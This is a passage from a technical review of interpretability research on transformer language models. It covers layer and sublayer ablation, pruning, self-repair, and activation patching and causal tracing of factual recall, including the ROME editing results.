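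For the first stage, they found an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that helps assemble long words such as "refurbishments". At the last fragment of such a word, the head attends most strongly to the first fragment. For the second stage, they trained classifiers on the residual stream at the word "bank" to tell whether it has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell.

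The deletion tests alone support a simpler division, with fragile layers at the ends and robust ones in between. The evidence for a boundary between the second and third stages comes from the logit lens and from neurons whose vectors are readable through the unembedding. Both methods miss predictions that the residual stream holds in a form the unembedding can't read. Lombardo and colleagues used trained lenses to show that a linear map can often find the token the model finally predicts after a single layer, so "feature engineering" may involve more progress towards the prediction than the logit lens shows.

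Experiments that change the model give better evidence that the upper layers sharpen the prediction. Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the upper half made the final prediction more confident than in the original model, and repeating layers at 80 to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. They acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer may take part in several stages.

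### Removing attention and feed-forward sublayers one by one

Deleting a whole layer can't show which of its sublayers the model needed. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) removed attention and feed-forward sublayers separately and measured accuracy on six sets of questions about reading, science and everyday reasoning. The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, whose feed-forward sublayers each contain eight alternative networks called experts.

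In each model, three sublayers near the bottom stood out. Zhang and colleagues call them cornerstone layers. The table shows the average fall in performance across the six tests, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Cornerstone sublayers | Fall after removing one cornerstone | Fall after removing one other sublayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 1 | 29.3% | 1.6% |
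| Llama 3 70B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 3 | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 1 | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Removing one cornerstone sublayer often lowered the Llama models' accuracy to chance. Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six tests, perhaps because its mixture-of-experts design makes it less reliant on any one sublayer. Six of the nine cornerstones are feed-forward sublayers. Removing a single attention or feed-forward sublayer higher in the model usually did little harm.

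Zhang and colleagues also estimated each sublayer's Shapley value, which averages its contribution over many combinations of the other sublayers. The three highest values in each model made up 29 to 38% of the total. Some late sublayers also scored highly. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about text passages, Mixtral's last attention sublayer had the highest value, at 28% of the total.

There are too many possible combinations to test them all, so the study sampled only those that left out a run of at most four neighbouring sublayers. Two distant sublayers are therefore never removed together. If they can substitute for each other, both could get a low value even if the model always needs at least one of the two.

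### Layers that matter for mathematics

A layer that can be removed with little effect on ordinary text may be essential for a particular task. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH500, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

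On mathematics, removing certain middle or upper layers lowered accuracy by 60 to 80%. The most important were layers 15 and 18 in Llama, which has 32 layers, and layer 23 in Qwen, which has 28. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluent text but could no longer solve most of the problems. On TriviaQA, the largest falls were only 10 to 30%. (These figures presumably leave out the earliest layers, since both models stopped writing coherent text without them.)

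The same layers mattered in versions of the models trained further on instructions, on another model's answers, or by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They also mattered at all five levels of difficulty. Nepal and colleagues conclude that these layers acquire their role during the original training and mostly keep it through later training.

Answer length could explain part of the contrast with TriviaQA. A damaged model that gets each token right 99% of the time will complete a five-token answer correctly 95% of the time, but a 100-token solution only 37% of the time. Length can't be the whole explanation, because every removal would then do similar damage to long solutions, but the losses are concentrated in a few layers. Still, a 70% fall in accuracy needn't reflect an equally large change in the typical token's probability.

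Nepal and colleagues also investigated why these layers matter. They clustered the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their residual streams and compared each layer's clusters with the first layer's. On mathematics, the clusters changed most around layers 13 to 18 in Llama and 20 to 25 in Qwen, the regions that contain the critical layers. On TriviaQA, they changed little. The researchers consider this analysis exploratory because they used only one long prompt for each task.

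### Removing equal numbers of attention and feed-forward sublayers

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of sublayer comes from He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*. They ranked sublayers by how much each one changed the direction of the stream, removed the lowest-ranked ones all at once, and tested the model without retraining it. If X is the stream before the sublayer and Y is the stream after its write, the importance score is

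S = 1 − cos(X, Y)

A sublayer whose write is perpendicular to the stream scores 0.02 if the write is 20% as long as the stream, and 0.11 if it is half as long. A write that only lengthens the stream scores 0, however large it is. The score measures how much a sublayer changes the stream's direction, but not whether that change affects the prediction. Choosing sublayers by this score therefore takes little compute, but benchmark results after removal are better evidence of whether those sublayers matter.

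He and colleagues removed eight attention sublayers, eight feed-forward sublayers or eight whole layers from Llama-2-13B (40 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers). The table shows the results. The average covers eight benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Removed | Llama-2-13B average | Llama-2-13B MMLU | Llama-2-13B HellaSwag | Mistral-7B average | Mistral-7B MMLU | Mistral-7B HellaSwag |
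|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 55.1 | 82.2 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 83.2 |
| 8 attention sublayers | 68.1 | 54.5 | 82.2 | 69.8 | 62.2 | 82.3 |
| 8 feed-forward sublayers | 61.9 | 54.5 | 75.6 | 53.4 | 53.3 | 33.6 |
| 8 whole layers | 60.7 | 53.8 | 75.3 | 58.6 | 60.0 | 63.9 |

Removing attention sublayers barely hurt the models' performance, but removing feed-forward sublayers hurt it a great deal. In Llama-2-13B, removing whole layers was only slightly worse than removing feed-forward sublayers alone, so most of the damage from removing a layer seems to come from losing its feed-forward sublayer. Mistral did better without eight whole layers than without eight feed-forward sublayers. One reason may be that the method ranks layers and sublayers separately, so the eight layers don't necessarily contain the same eight feed-forward sublayers. Another may be that the attention sublayers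 left in place add vectors that the missing feed-forward sublayers would normally process.

Removing equal numbers of attention and feed-forward sublayers removes different amounts of the model. *GatePrune* (2025) reports that in LLaMA-7B an attention sublayer has about 67 million parameters and a feed-forward sublayer about 135 million. If the ratio is similar in Llama-2-13B, it is fairer to compare removing eight attention sublayers with removing four feed-forward ones, which gives averages of 68.1 and 66.9. With 16 attention sublayers or eight feed-forward ones removed, the averages are 66.1 and 61.9. Feed-forward sublayers still matter more on these tests, but the gap is smaller than when equal numbers are removed.

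Larger models could lose more of their attention sublayers with little effect on performance. Llama-3-70B averaged 75.2 without 32 of its 80 attention sublayers, compared with 75.1 for the intact model. Llama-2-70B lost only 2.4% of its performance when He and colleagues removed half of its attention sublayers. The smaller Llama-3-8B's average over four benchmarks fell from 67.6 to 65.8 after 12 removals, 55.4 after 16 and 38.6 after 20, by which point its MMLU score was no better than guessing.

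Other studies from the same year found similar results. *A Deeper Look at Depth Pruning of LLMs* reports that removing up to a third of Mistral 7B's attention sublayers did not lower its MMLU score. *Attention Is All You Need but You Don't Need All of It* reports that removing a third of the attention sublayers from Llama-2-13B lowered average performance by 0.9% in one version of the paper and 1.8% in another.

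### Tests on newer models

Later work broadly supports the result for attention and finds a similar limit. In *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025), Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 each kept their accuracy with up to about 12 of their 32 attention sublayers removed, then declined. Choosing which sublayers to remove by estimated entropy worked better than choosing by cosine similarity, so some of the damage in other studies may come from a poor choice of sublayers.

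There is less new evidence about feed-forward sublayers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removes up to 16 attention sublayers but keeps the feed-forward ones, because earlier studies found that removing them did damage. It repeats a claim that Mistral's MMLU accuracy falls from over 60% to below 30% after four feed-forward sublayers are removed. In He and colleagues' table, however, accuracy falls only from 62.5% to 61.7% after four removals, and the large losses are on other tests. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a journal version of their earlier study, so it isn't an independent replication.

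The attention sublayers that can be removed from a model are mostly in its upper half, though not at the very top. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) ranks attention sublayers by how readily they can be removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first 12 are layers 18 to 29, and the first 16 are layers 15 to 30. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, the first 32 are layers 40 to 71. The bottom attention sublayer is last in both rankings, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues.

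Layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B is therefore among the first 12 layers to lose its attention, although Nepal and colleagues found that the same model needs layer 18 for mathematics. Both findings could be true if the mathematics depends on the layer's feed-forward sublayer. But the ranking is based on C4, a collection of web text, so it could also underestimate the importance of an attention sublayer that matters mainly for mathematics. The main benchmarks used by He and colleagues don't show which explanation is right, because none requires the model to write out a calculation. In Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's earlier experiments, a model specialised in mathematics could no longer do simple sums without attention in its upper layers.

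The layers that are easiest to remove also differ between model families. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) lists the layers removed by ShortGPT, a method that deletes those whose input and output are most similar. It removes layers 21 to 30 from Llama-2-7B, but 11 of the 28 layers from Qwen2.5-7B, ten of them between layers 4 and 15. It is therefore fair to call the upper layers redundant in the Llama models, but not in every transformer.

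### Removing the deeper layers and retraining

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed much larger parts of the model. They tested seven models from the Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To remove n layers, they looked for the run of n neighbouring layers that turned the stream least between its start and its end. They measured the turn at the last token of each text as

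d = (1/π) × arccos(cos(x_start, x_end))

where x_start is the stream entering the run and x_end is the stream leaving it. A value of 0 means that the direction stayed the same, and 0.5 means that it turned by 90 degrees. The smallest values were usually in the deeper layers. Runs that included the last layer had some of the largest values, so the method generally kept that layer.

Researchers often did some retraining after the removal, which Gromov and colleagues call healing. They used QLoRA, which stores the model's weights at low precision and trains only small additions to them, on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4. Healing slightly improved scores on question-answering tests and restored much of the models' ability to predict ordinary text.

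With healing, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came after removing 45 to 55% of layers in the Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. BoolQ accuracy followed a similar pattern. Next-token prediction loss, however, rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed, even past the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. So the deeper layers do contribute to predicting ordinary text, but MMLU accuracy doesn't reflect that contribution.

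Some tasks were much less robust to layer removal. In Llama-2-70B, removing even a few layers lowered performance on HellaSwag and on the word problems of GSM8K. GSM8K requires the model to write out its working, so Gromov and colleagues tested whether long answers were the cause by having the model write out its reasoning before each MMLU answer. Accuracy again stayed flat at first as layers were removed. They took this as initial evidence that the shallow layers hold most of the knowledge, while the deeper ones help with reasoning.

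HellaSwag fits this explanation less well than GSM8K does. The model chooses an ending by comparing the probabilities it assigns to several continuations, so the test is close to next-token prediction, and scores may fall just because those probabilities have become less accurate. The results of He and colleagues suggest that this damage comes mainly from removing feed-forward sublayers. In Llama-2-13B, removing eight feed-forward sublayers lowered the HellaSwag score by 6.6 points and removing eight whole layers lowered it by 6.9, but removing eight attention sublayers didn't change it. MMLU fell by no more than 1.3 points in any of these cases.

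Healing also changes what the experiment measures. Without it, the test shows how well the existing layers work when others are missing. Healing lets the remaining layers adapt, so a good score afterwards shows that a smaller model can learn the task, even if the original model relied on the missing layers. When Gromov and colleagues simply removed the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B except the last, the model did badly at first, but after healing it nearly matched the version with the carefully chosen cut. They argue that such brief training mostly repairs the join between layers and doesn't teach new knowledge.

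Later studies support the idea that models underuse their upper layers, but not the idea that those layers are useless. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* found that Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, trained in several ways, underuse their depth. Csordás and colleagues found that nearly all layers matter for predicting the next token, even though the upper ones depend little on each other. The clearest exception to any general rule about deep layers comes from Nepal and colleagues, who found that a single layer more than four-fifths of the way up Qwen-2.5-7B was critical for mathematics.

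### Self-repair

A removal may also do little damage because other components make up for it, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. In their model, removing one attention sublayer made a later attention sublayer contribute more to the right answer. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups to form by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

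*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended the result to single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. Repair was common, but on average it restored only part of the removed head's direct effect. The amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the other components overcorrected, leaving the right token with a higher logit than before the head was removed.

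Some of this repair happens without any later layer changing its output. The model divides the final stream by its size, s, so removing a vector that made the stream longer increases the weight of everything else. Suppose "Paris" leads "London" by 10 logits when s is 1, and one head supplies 4 of them. Removing the head would leave a lead of 6 if s stayed at 1. If s falls to 0.9, the lead is 6.7, which recovers about a sixth of the 4 logits lost. *Explorations of Self-Repair* found that this mechanism could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part of the repair came from small groups of feed-forward neurons that normally cancel some of what the head adds, and so cancel less when it is removed. The opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured could have a similar effect when researchers remove a whole layer.

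True backups are a bigger problem for removal tests. In the toy model from the start, the attention sublayer of layer 2 added 4 to the logit of "Paris", and a feed-forward sublayer could add the same amount if attention didn't. The logit then falls by 4 if both sublayers are removed, but doesn't change if only one is. Testing one sublayer at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although the attention sublayer provides most of the lead in the intact model. The Shapley value would give each sublayer 2 logits, which reflects that the model needs one of them but not both. It wouldn't show which one the model normally uses, but the direct effect does, since it is 4 for attention and 0 for the feed-forward sublayer.

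Backups could also explain why accuracy can hold steady for many removals and then collapse. In the example, accuracy doesn't change when either sublayer is removed alone, but it collapses when both are removed. Llama-3-8B lost 1.8 points over its first 12 attention removals and another 10.4 over the next four. Losing backups would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the right answer's lead shrank gradually, because accuracy doesn't change until a wrong answer overtakes the right one. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to remove sublayers in pairs and groups and record the logits as well as the accuracy.

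A large drop in performance after removing a sublayer is easier to interpret than a small one. A large drop means that the intact model depends on something in the sublayer's output, though with zero ablation this may be only the constant part. A small drop may mean that the sublayer contributed little, that other components can compensate for its removal, or that the benchmark doesn't test what it contributed.

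## Tracing facts and other specific predictions by activation patching

Removing a sublayer can show that the model depends on its output, but not whether it depends on the information in that output or only on the constant part. Activation patching can distinguish these cases. It copies an internal vector from one run of the model into a run on a slightly different input, so copying a vector that is the same in both runs has no effect. Researchers have used activation patching mostly to study facts, and it is the main source of the claim that feed-forward sublayers in the middle of a model store facts.

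### Causal tracing step by step

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching that they call causal tracing. It takes three runs of the same prompt:

- In the clean run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers save every internal vector and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
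- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses much of the information about what the sentence describes, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one vector, at one layer and one token position, with its value from the clean run. Every later layer then recomputes.

The score for the vector is the probability it recovers:

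effect = p(answer | corrupted, one vector restored) − p(answer | corrupted)

Meng and colleagues call this an indirect effect, because the noise reaches the output through the vector. The effect includes both the vector's own contribution to the final logits and its influence on later layers, so it is closer to what this report has called a total effect.

In the toy model introduced at the start, a feed-forward sublayer tags the stream at "France" and an attention head copies the tag to "is". Corrupting "France" removes the tag and lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.993 to 0.731. Restoring either the feed-forward output at "France" or the attention output at "is" brings it back to 0.993, so each scores the full 0.262. These scores show where the missing information passes through, but like other total effects, they don't add up to the total drop.

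### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted runs. They report this difference, the total effect, as 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of the total effect they recovered at the best layer for each kind of vector.

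| Restored | Token position | Layer | Points recovered | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten feed-forward outputs | Last token of the subject | Centred on 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the subject | Best run of ten | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | Centred on 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

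At the subject's last token, feed-forward sublayers recovered about four times as much as attention. The claim about middle feed-forward sublayers is based on this result. But the late attention outputs at the end of the prompt recovered slightly more than the feed-forward outputs did. Meng and colleagues weren't surprised by a strong effect just before the prediction, so they focused on the earlier site, as later accounts of the paper often do.

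Restoring a single sublayer output had almost no effect, so they restored runs of ten and concluded that the information builds up over several layers. Measuring the effect in probability probably exaggerates the difference between restoring one output and restoring ten. In an example trace from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a drop of about 9.4 in its logit if the other logits stay fixed. A sublayer that restored a tenth of that drop would raise the probability only to 0.0026 and would seem to have almost no effect, although ten such sublayers together would restore the answer completely. Restoring runs of ten also makes the location less precise. The peak "at layer 17" comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, more than a fifth of the model.

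A further experiment tested whether the feed-forward sublayers at the subject process the information there or only pass it on. The researchers restored the stream at the subject's last token but held that token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked nearly as well as before. So the clean stream in the lowest layers identifies the subject, but the middle feed-forward sublayers have to process it before it helps produce the answer. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no comparable difference.

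From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle feed-forward sublayer recognises the subject and adds some of the subject's properties to the stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. They found a similar pattern in four other models, from GPT-2 Medium to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although the layers with the largest effects differed. In GPT-NeoX and the 28-layer GPT-J, attention in the first few layers also had a noticeable effect at the subject's last token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) attributes this to attention combining the words of the subject's name, because blocking the path through attention at that token didn't shift the curve of effects.

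The last token of the subject isn't always decisive. For "Windows Media Player", the feed-forward sublayers that mattered for predicting "Microsoft" were at "Windows". In predicting where Madame de Montesson died, the model seemed to rely mainly on the title "Madame", which suggests a guess at a French city more than recall of a stored fact about her.

### From subject to answer

Causal tracing shows where restoring information is enough to recover the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied when information moves to the last token. Using about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions. They set the attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weights zero. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at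 a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer can often get through in the next.

Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation (such as "is owned by"), lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

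Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to facts. The models attend heavily to the first token of any text, and blocking attention to it harms predictions whatever the token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was about 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 lowered the probability by about 20% with the first position blocked and by less than 5% with it unblocked. The two peaks remained in both models, but the broad effect between them was mostly an artefact of blocking the first position.

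#### Enrichment by feed-forward sublayers

Geva and colleagues then examined the stream at the subject's last token, before attention copies from it. They applied the unembedding and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Across many subjects, they measured the share of the 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject, after removing common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. They call the process enrichment, because the stream gains many attributes of the subject, most of which aren't needed to complete the prompt.

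To find the source, they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive sublayers at that token. Removing early feed-forward outputs cut the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention outputs. Part of the 88% drop may come from losing the constant part of the outputs, as with any zero ablation. And since the unembedding decodes early streams poorly, some of the rise in related tokens with depth may come from existing information changing form rather than new information being added. The result still agrees with Meng and colleagues' finding that feed-forward sublayers, rather than attention, matter at the subject, but it implicates lower layers as well as middle ones.

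#### Extraction by attention

Even when the residual stream at the subject contains fifty attributes, the model must still select the right one to give an answer. Geva and colleagues looked for this selection in the outputs of individual sublayers at the last position. They recorded an "extraction" whenever a sublayer's output, put through the unembedding by itself, ranked the model's final answer first.

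At least one attention sublayer extracted the answer for 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward sublayers. In GPT-J the figures were 76.7% and 41%. Blocking attention to the subject cut GPT-2 XL's attention rate to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other tokens cut it to 31.5%, so extraction depends on both the subject and the relation. Giving the attention sublayers an early, unprocessed version of the subject's stream cut the extraction rate by up to half, so extraction also depends on the enrichment of that stream.

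The attention heads do more than copy an answer that already ranks first in the subject's residual stream. When the answer ranked first in an attention output, it ranked about 1,000th on average in that stream. Some heads seem to store facts in their weights. For example, one in layer 37 maps "iPod" to "Apple". Geva and colleagues found a head with the right mapping for 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these heads were mostly in layers 24 to 45.

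This measure probably undercounts feed-forward sublayers, because it is applied to each output alone. Lv and colleagues found a feed-forward sublayer whose output favours the capital only once it is added to the residual stream, so this measure would not count it as an extraction. The log-probability score would give a fairer comparison.

Even with this bias, recall in these experiments depends on attention and feed-forward sublayers at several depths. Lower and middle feed-forward sublayers add information to the subject's representation, attention brings the relation to the last position, and attention in higher layers uses the relation to select the answer. Removing any of these steps can make the same prediction fail, so the claim that "facts are in the middle feed-forward layers" describes only one stage of recall.

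Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still describe broadly this sequence as the accepted picture, though with several mechanisms contributing to the last stage. They also tested which internal vectors identify the relation by training simple classifiers on vectors from the position just before the answer, using five examples of each of five relations. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 91.1% with the separate outputs of attention heads, 86.8% with the undivided attention state and 85.9% with the feed-forward one. This fits the idea that heads carry information about the relation, but the model may not use the same information as the classifiers.

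### Several partial answers that add up

Geva and colleagues' account suggests a lookup in which the relation selects one attribute of the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less orderly process. They worked mainly on Pythia-2.8b, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured direct effects on the logits and split each attention head's effect by source token, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens.

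They found four kinds of contribution to the right answer, all at the last position:

- Subject heads read mostly from the subject and raise its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them. Such a head still raises "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
- Relation heads read mostly from the relation and raise many possible answers, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
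- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward sublayers also raise many answers of the right type.

They counted a head as a subject head if its average effect through the subject's tokens was more than ten times its effect through the relation's tokens, and as a relation head if its effect through the relation's tokens was more than ten times its effect through the subject's.

Attention heads that don't single out the right answer individually can do so when their contributions are added. Suppose a model is predicting which country the Colosseum is in, and the only candidates are "Italy", "Rome" and "Spain", all starting with a logit of 0. A subject head adds 2 to "Italy" and "Rome", which gives each a probability of 0.47. A relation head adds 2 to "Italy" and "Spain", which on its own would also leave a tie. Together they give "Italy" a logit of 4 and the others 2, and the probability of "Italy"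 rises to 0.79.

This exposes a limit of causal tracing as Meng and colleagues used it, because they added noise only to the subject. A relation head that raises every country by the same amount in both runs scores zero, even if the prediction depends on it, because restoring its output changes nothing. Chughtai and colleagues used the same property as a test. When they patched the strongest relation heads, performance didn't fall on average, which they took as evidence that these heads don't depend on the subject. This result doesn't show that the heads are unimportant.

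The study is limited by its use of handwritten prompts and by counting a prompt as correct if the answer is among the model's top ten tokens, although the answer usually ranked first. It also provides more evidence about the last stage than about enrichment, which has no direct effect on the answer.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, that layer should be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues tested their account with an editing method called ROME, which rewrites a single feed-forward sublayer. Write W for the sublayer's second matrix and k for the numbers that enter it, so that the output is Wk. ROME takes k*, the average value of k at the subject's last token over several short texts, and searches for an output v* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix to

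W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes the inputs the sublayer usually receives and is used to keep changes to the sublayer's other outputs as small as possible. On one set of test questions, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 22.2% of the time before such edits and 99.8% of the time after.

Hase and colleagues checked whether edits work better at the layers where tracing finds the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restored five neighbouring feed-forward outputs at a time, and edited each fact separately at nine layers. An edit might make the model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden". They scored it by

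rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the tracing effect had a correlation of −0.13 with the rewrite score. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Knowing which layer they had edited explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

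These figures are less decisive than they look because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of what the choice of layer explains must be the failure at layer 28. The other editing methods are a better test because their results varied more. Hase and colleagues also tried several editing goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing. So tracing is a poor guide to editing even when some edits fail.

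Hase and colleagues think tracing finds where the model carries a fact, while editing finds where an intervention can change it. In the toy model, an edit could make a later feed-forward sublayer at "France" subtract the tag for "Paris" and add one for "Rome" before attention copies the tag. The edit would succeed even though that layer never held the original fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to store it.

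Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any middle feed-forward sublayer could store any fact, so successful edits at many layers fit part of their account. But because edits work almost as well at other layers, ROME's high success rate can't confirm that the edited layer held the fact. Averages also hide much of the variation between facts. GPT-J's usual editing range is layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many individual facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

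### Redundant paths through the layers

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, June 2026) studied how many layers a model needs at the subject tokens to retrieve a fact. It tested 2,000 facts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first looked for the earliest layer after which the model needs no further processing of the subject. They copied the stream at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all higher layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". Then they looked for lower layers they could skip. Starting from the subject's embedding, they passed the stream directly from one chosen layer to another, making each jump as long as possible without losing the answer. The skipped layers received the stream of a different subject, such as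 Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. This prevented those layers from passing on anything useful about Merkel.

The search removed as many layers from the path as it could. A second search allowed the path to end anywhere in the model, to test whether deeper layers could perform the same function.

| Measurement | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer of the first path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
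| Average length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Retrieving a typical fact therefore takes several layers. The evidence for gaps is weaker in Llama, where two-thirds of the paths skip no layers and the average skip is only 0.7 layers, compared with 2.0 in Qwen.

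The paths also end earlier than "middle layers" suggests, about a seventh of the way up Llama and a little over a fifth of the way up Qwen. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that capitals needed processing up to about layer 15 of 32 when they froze every earlier token. Both results can be right, because Hochman and colleagues froze only the subject, so the words after it could continue the retrieval in higher layers.

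The finished state of the subject was often not enough. When the researchers supplied it only to the layers above the path and gave every lower layer the wrong subject, Llama stopped producing the answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Later tokens must therefore sometimes use states of the subject from partway along the path. For about a third of facts in each model, the beginning of one path could also be joined to the end of another to form a new path that worked.

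Hochman and colleagues think this may explain the disagreement between tracing and editing. If recalling a fact takes a series of transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, wherever the fact's information came from. They didn't test this explanation by editing the models.

It is also unclear how much of the redundancy matters in normal use. The alternative paths appear in runs where most of the skipped layers contain another person's data, and Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use them otherwise. In Llama, changing what the skipped layers received moved the average end of the alternative path from layer 13.93 to 17.73, while the first path barely moved. The alternative paths may be backups like those in self-repair, or they may exist only because of the intervention. These experiments also patch whole layers, so they don't separate the contributions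 of attention and feed-forward sublayers along a path.

### Restoring and corrupting give different answers

Causal tracing restores a component's clean vector in a corrupted run to test whether this is enough to bring back the answer. Researchers can also do the reverse and put the component's corrupted vector into a clean run, which tests whether the model can still produce the answer without the component's correct output.

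Suppose two attention heads each carry "France" to the last position, and either is enough for the model to answer "Paris". Restoring one head in a corrupted run recovers the answer, so both heads look important. Corrupting one head in a clean run changes nothing, so both look unimportant. If a later feed-forward neuron instead responds only when both heads deliver their information, restoring one head does nothing and corrupting one removes the answer. A component's rank can therefore change with the direction of the patch, even for the same model and prompt. Redundant retrieval of the kind Hochman and colleagues describe would make restoration look more successful than corruption.

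Patching on tasks other than factual recall gives different bands of layers again. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They patched components between 71 pairs of prompts with stated time horizons. Attention in layer 24 had the largest effect, followed by the feed-forward sublayers of layers 35 and 31, then attention in layer 21. Layer 24 also had the only attention sublayer that scored above 0.5 on their measure of how much disruption corrupting a sublayer causes.

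In a related task, the same model had to classify time horizons as short or long. Attention in layers 21 and 24 was again important. With this small change in the question, so was a group of feed-forward sublayers in layers 8 to 11 that hadn't stood out when the model chose between rewards. The best layers for reading and changing the preference again differed. A simple classifier read it best at layer 26, but adding a vector to the stream shifted the model's choices best at layers 19 to 22. These results come from one model and one financial task, so they are better evidence that the important bands vary than that layer 24 has a general role in decisions about time.

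### Why a band for facts is not a ranking of layers

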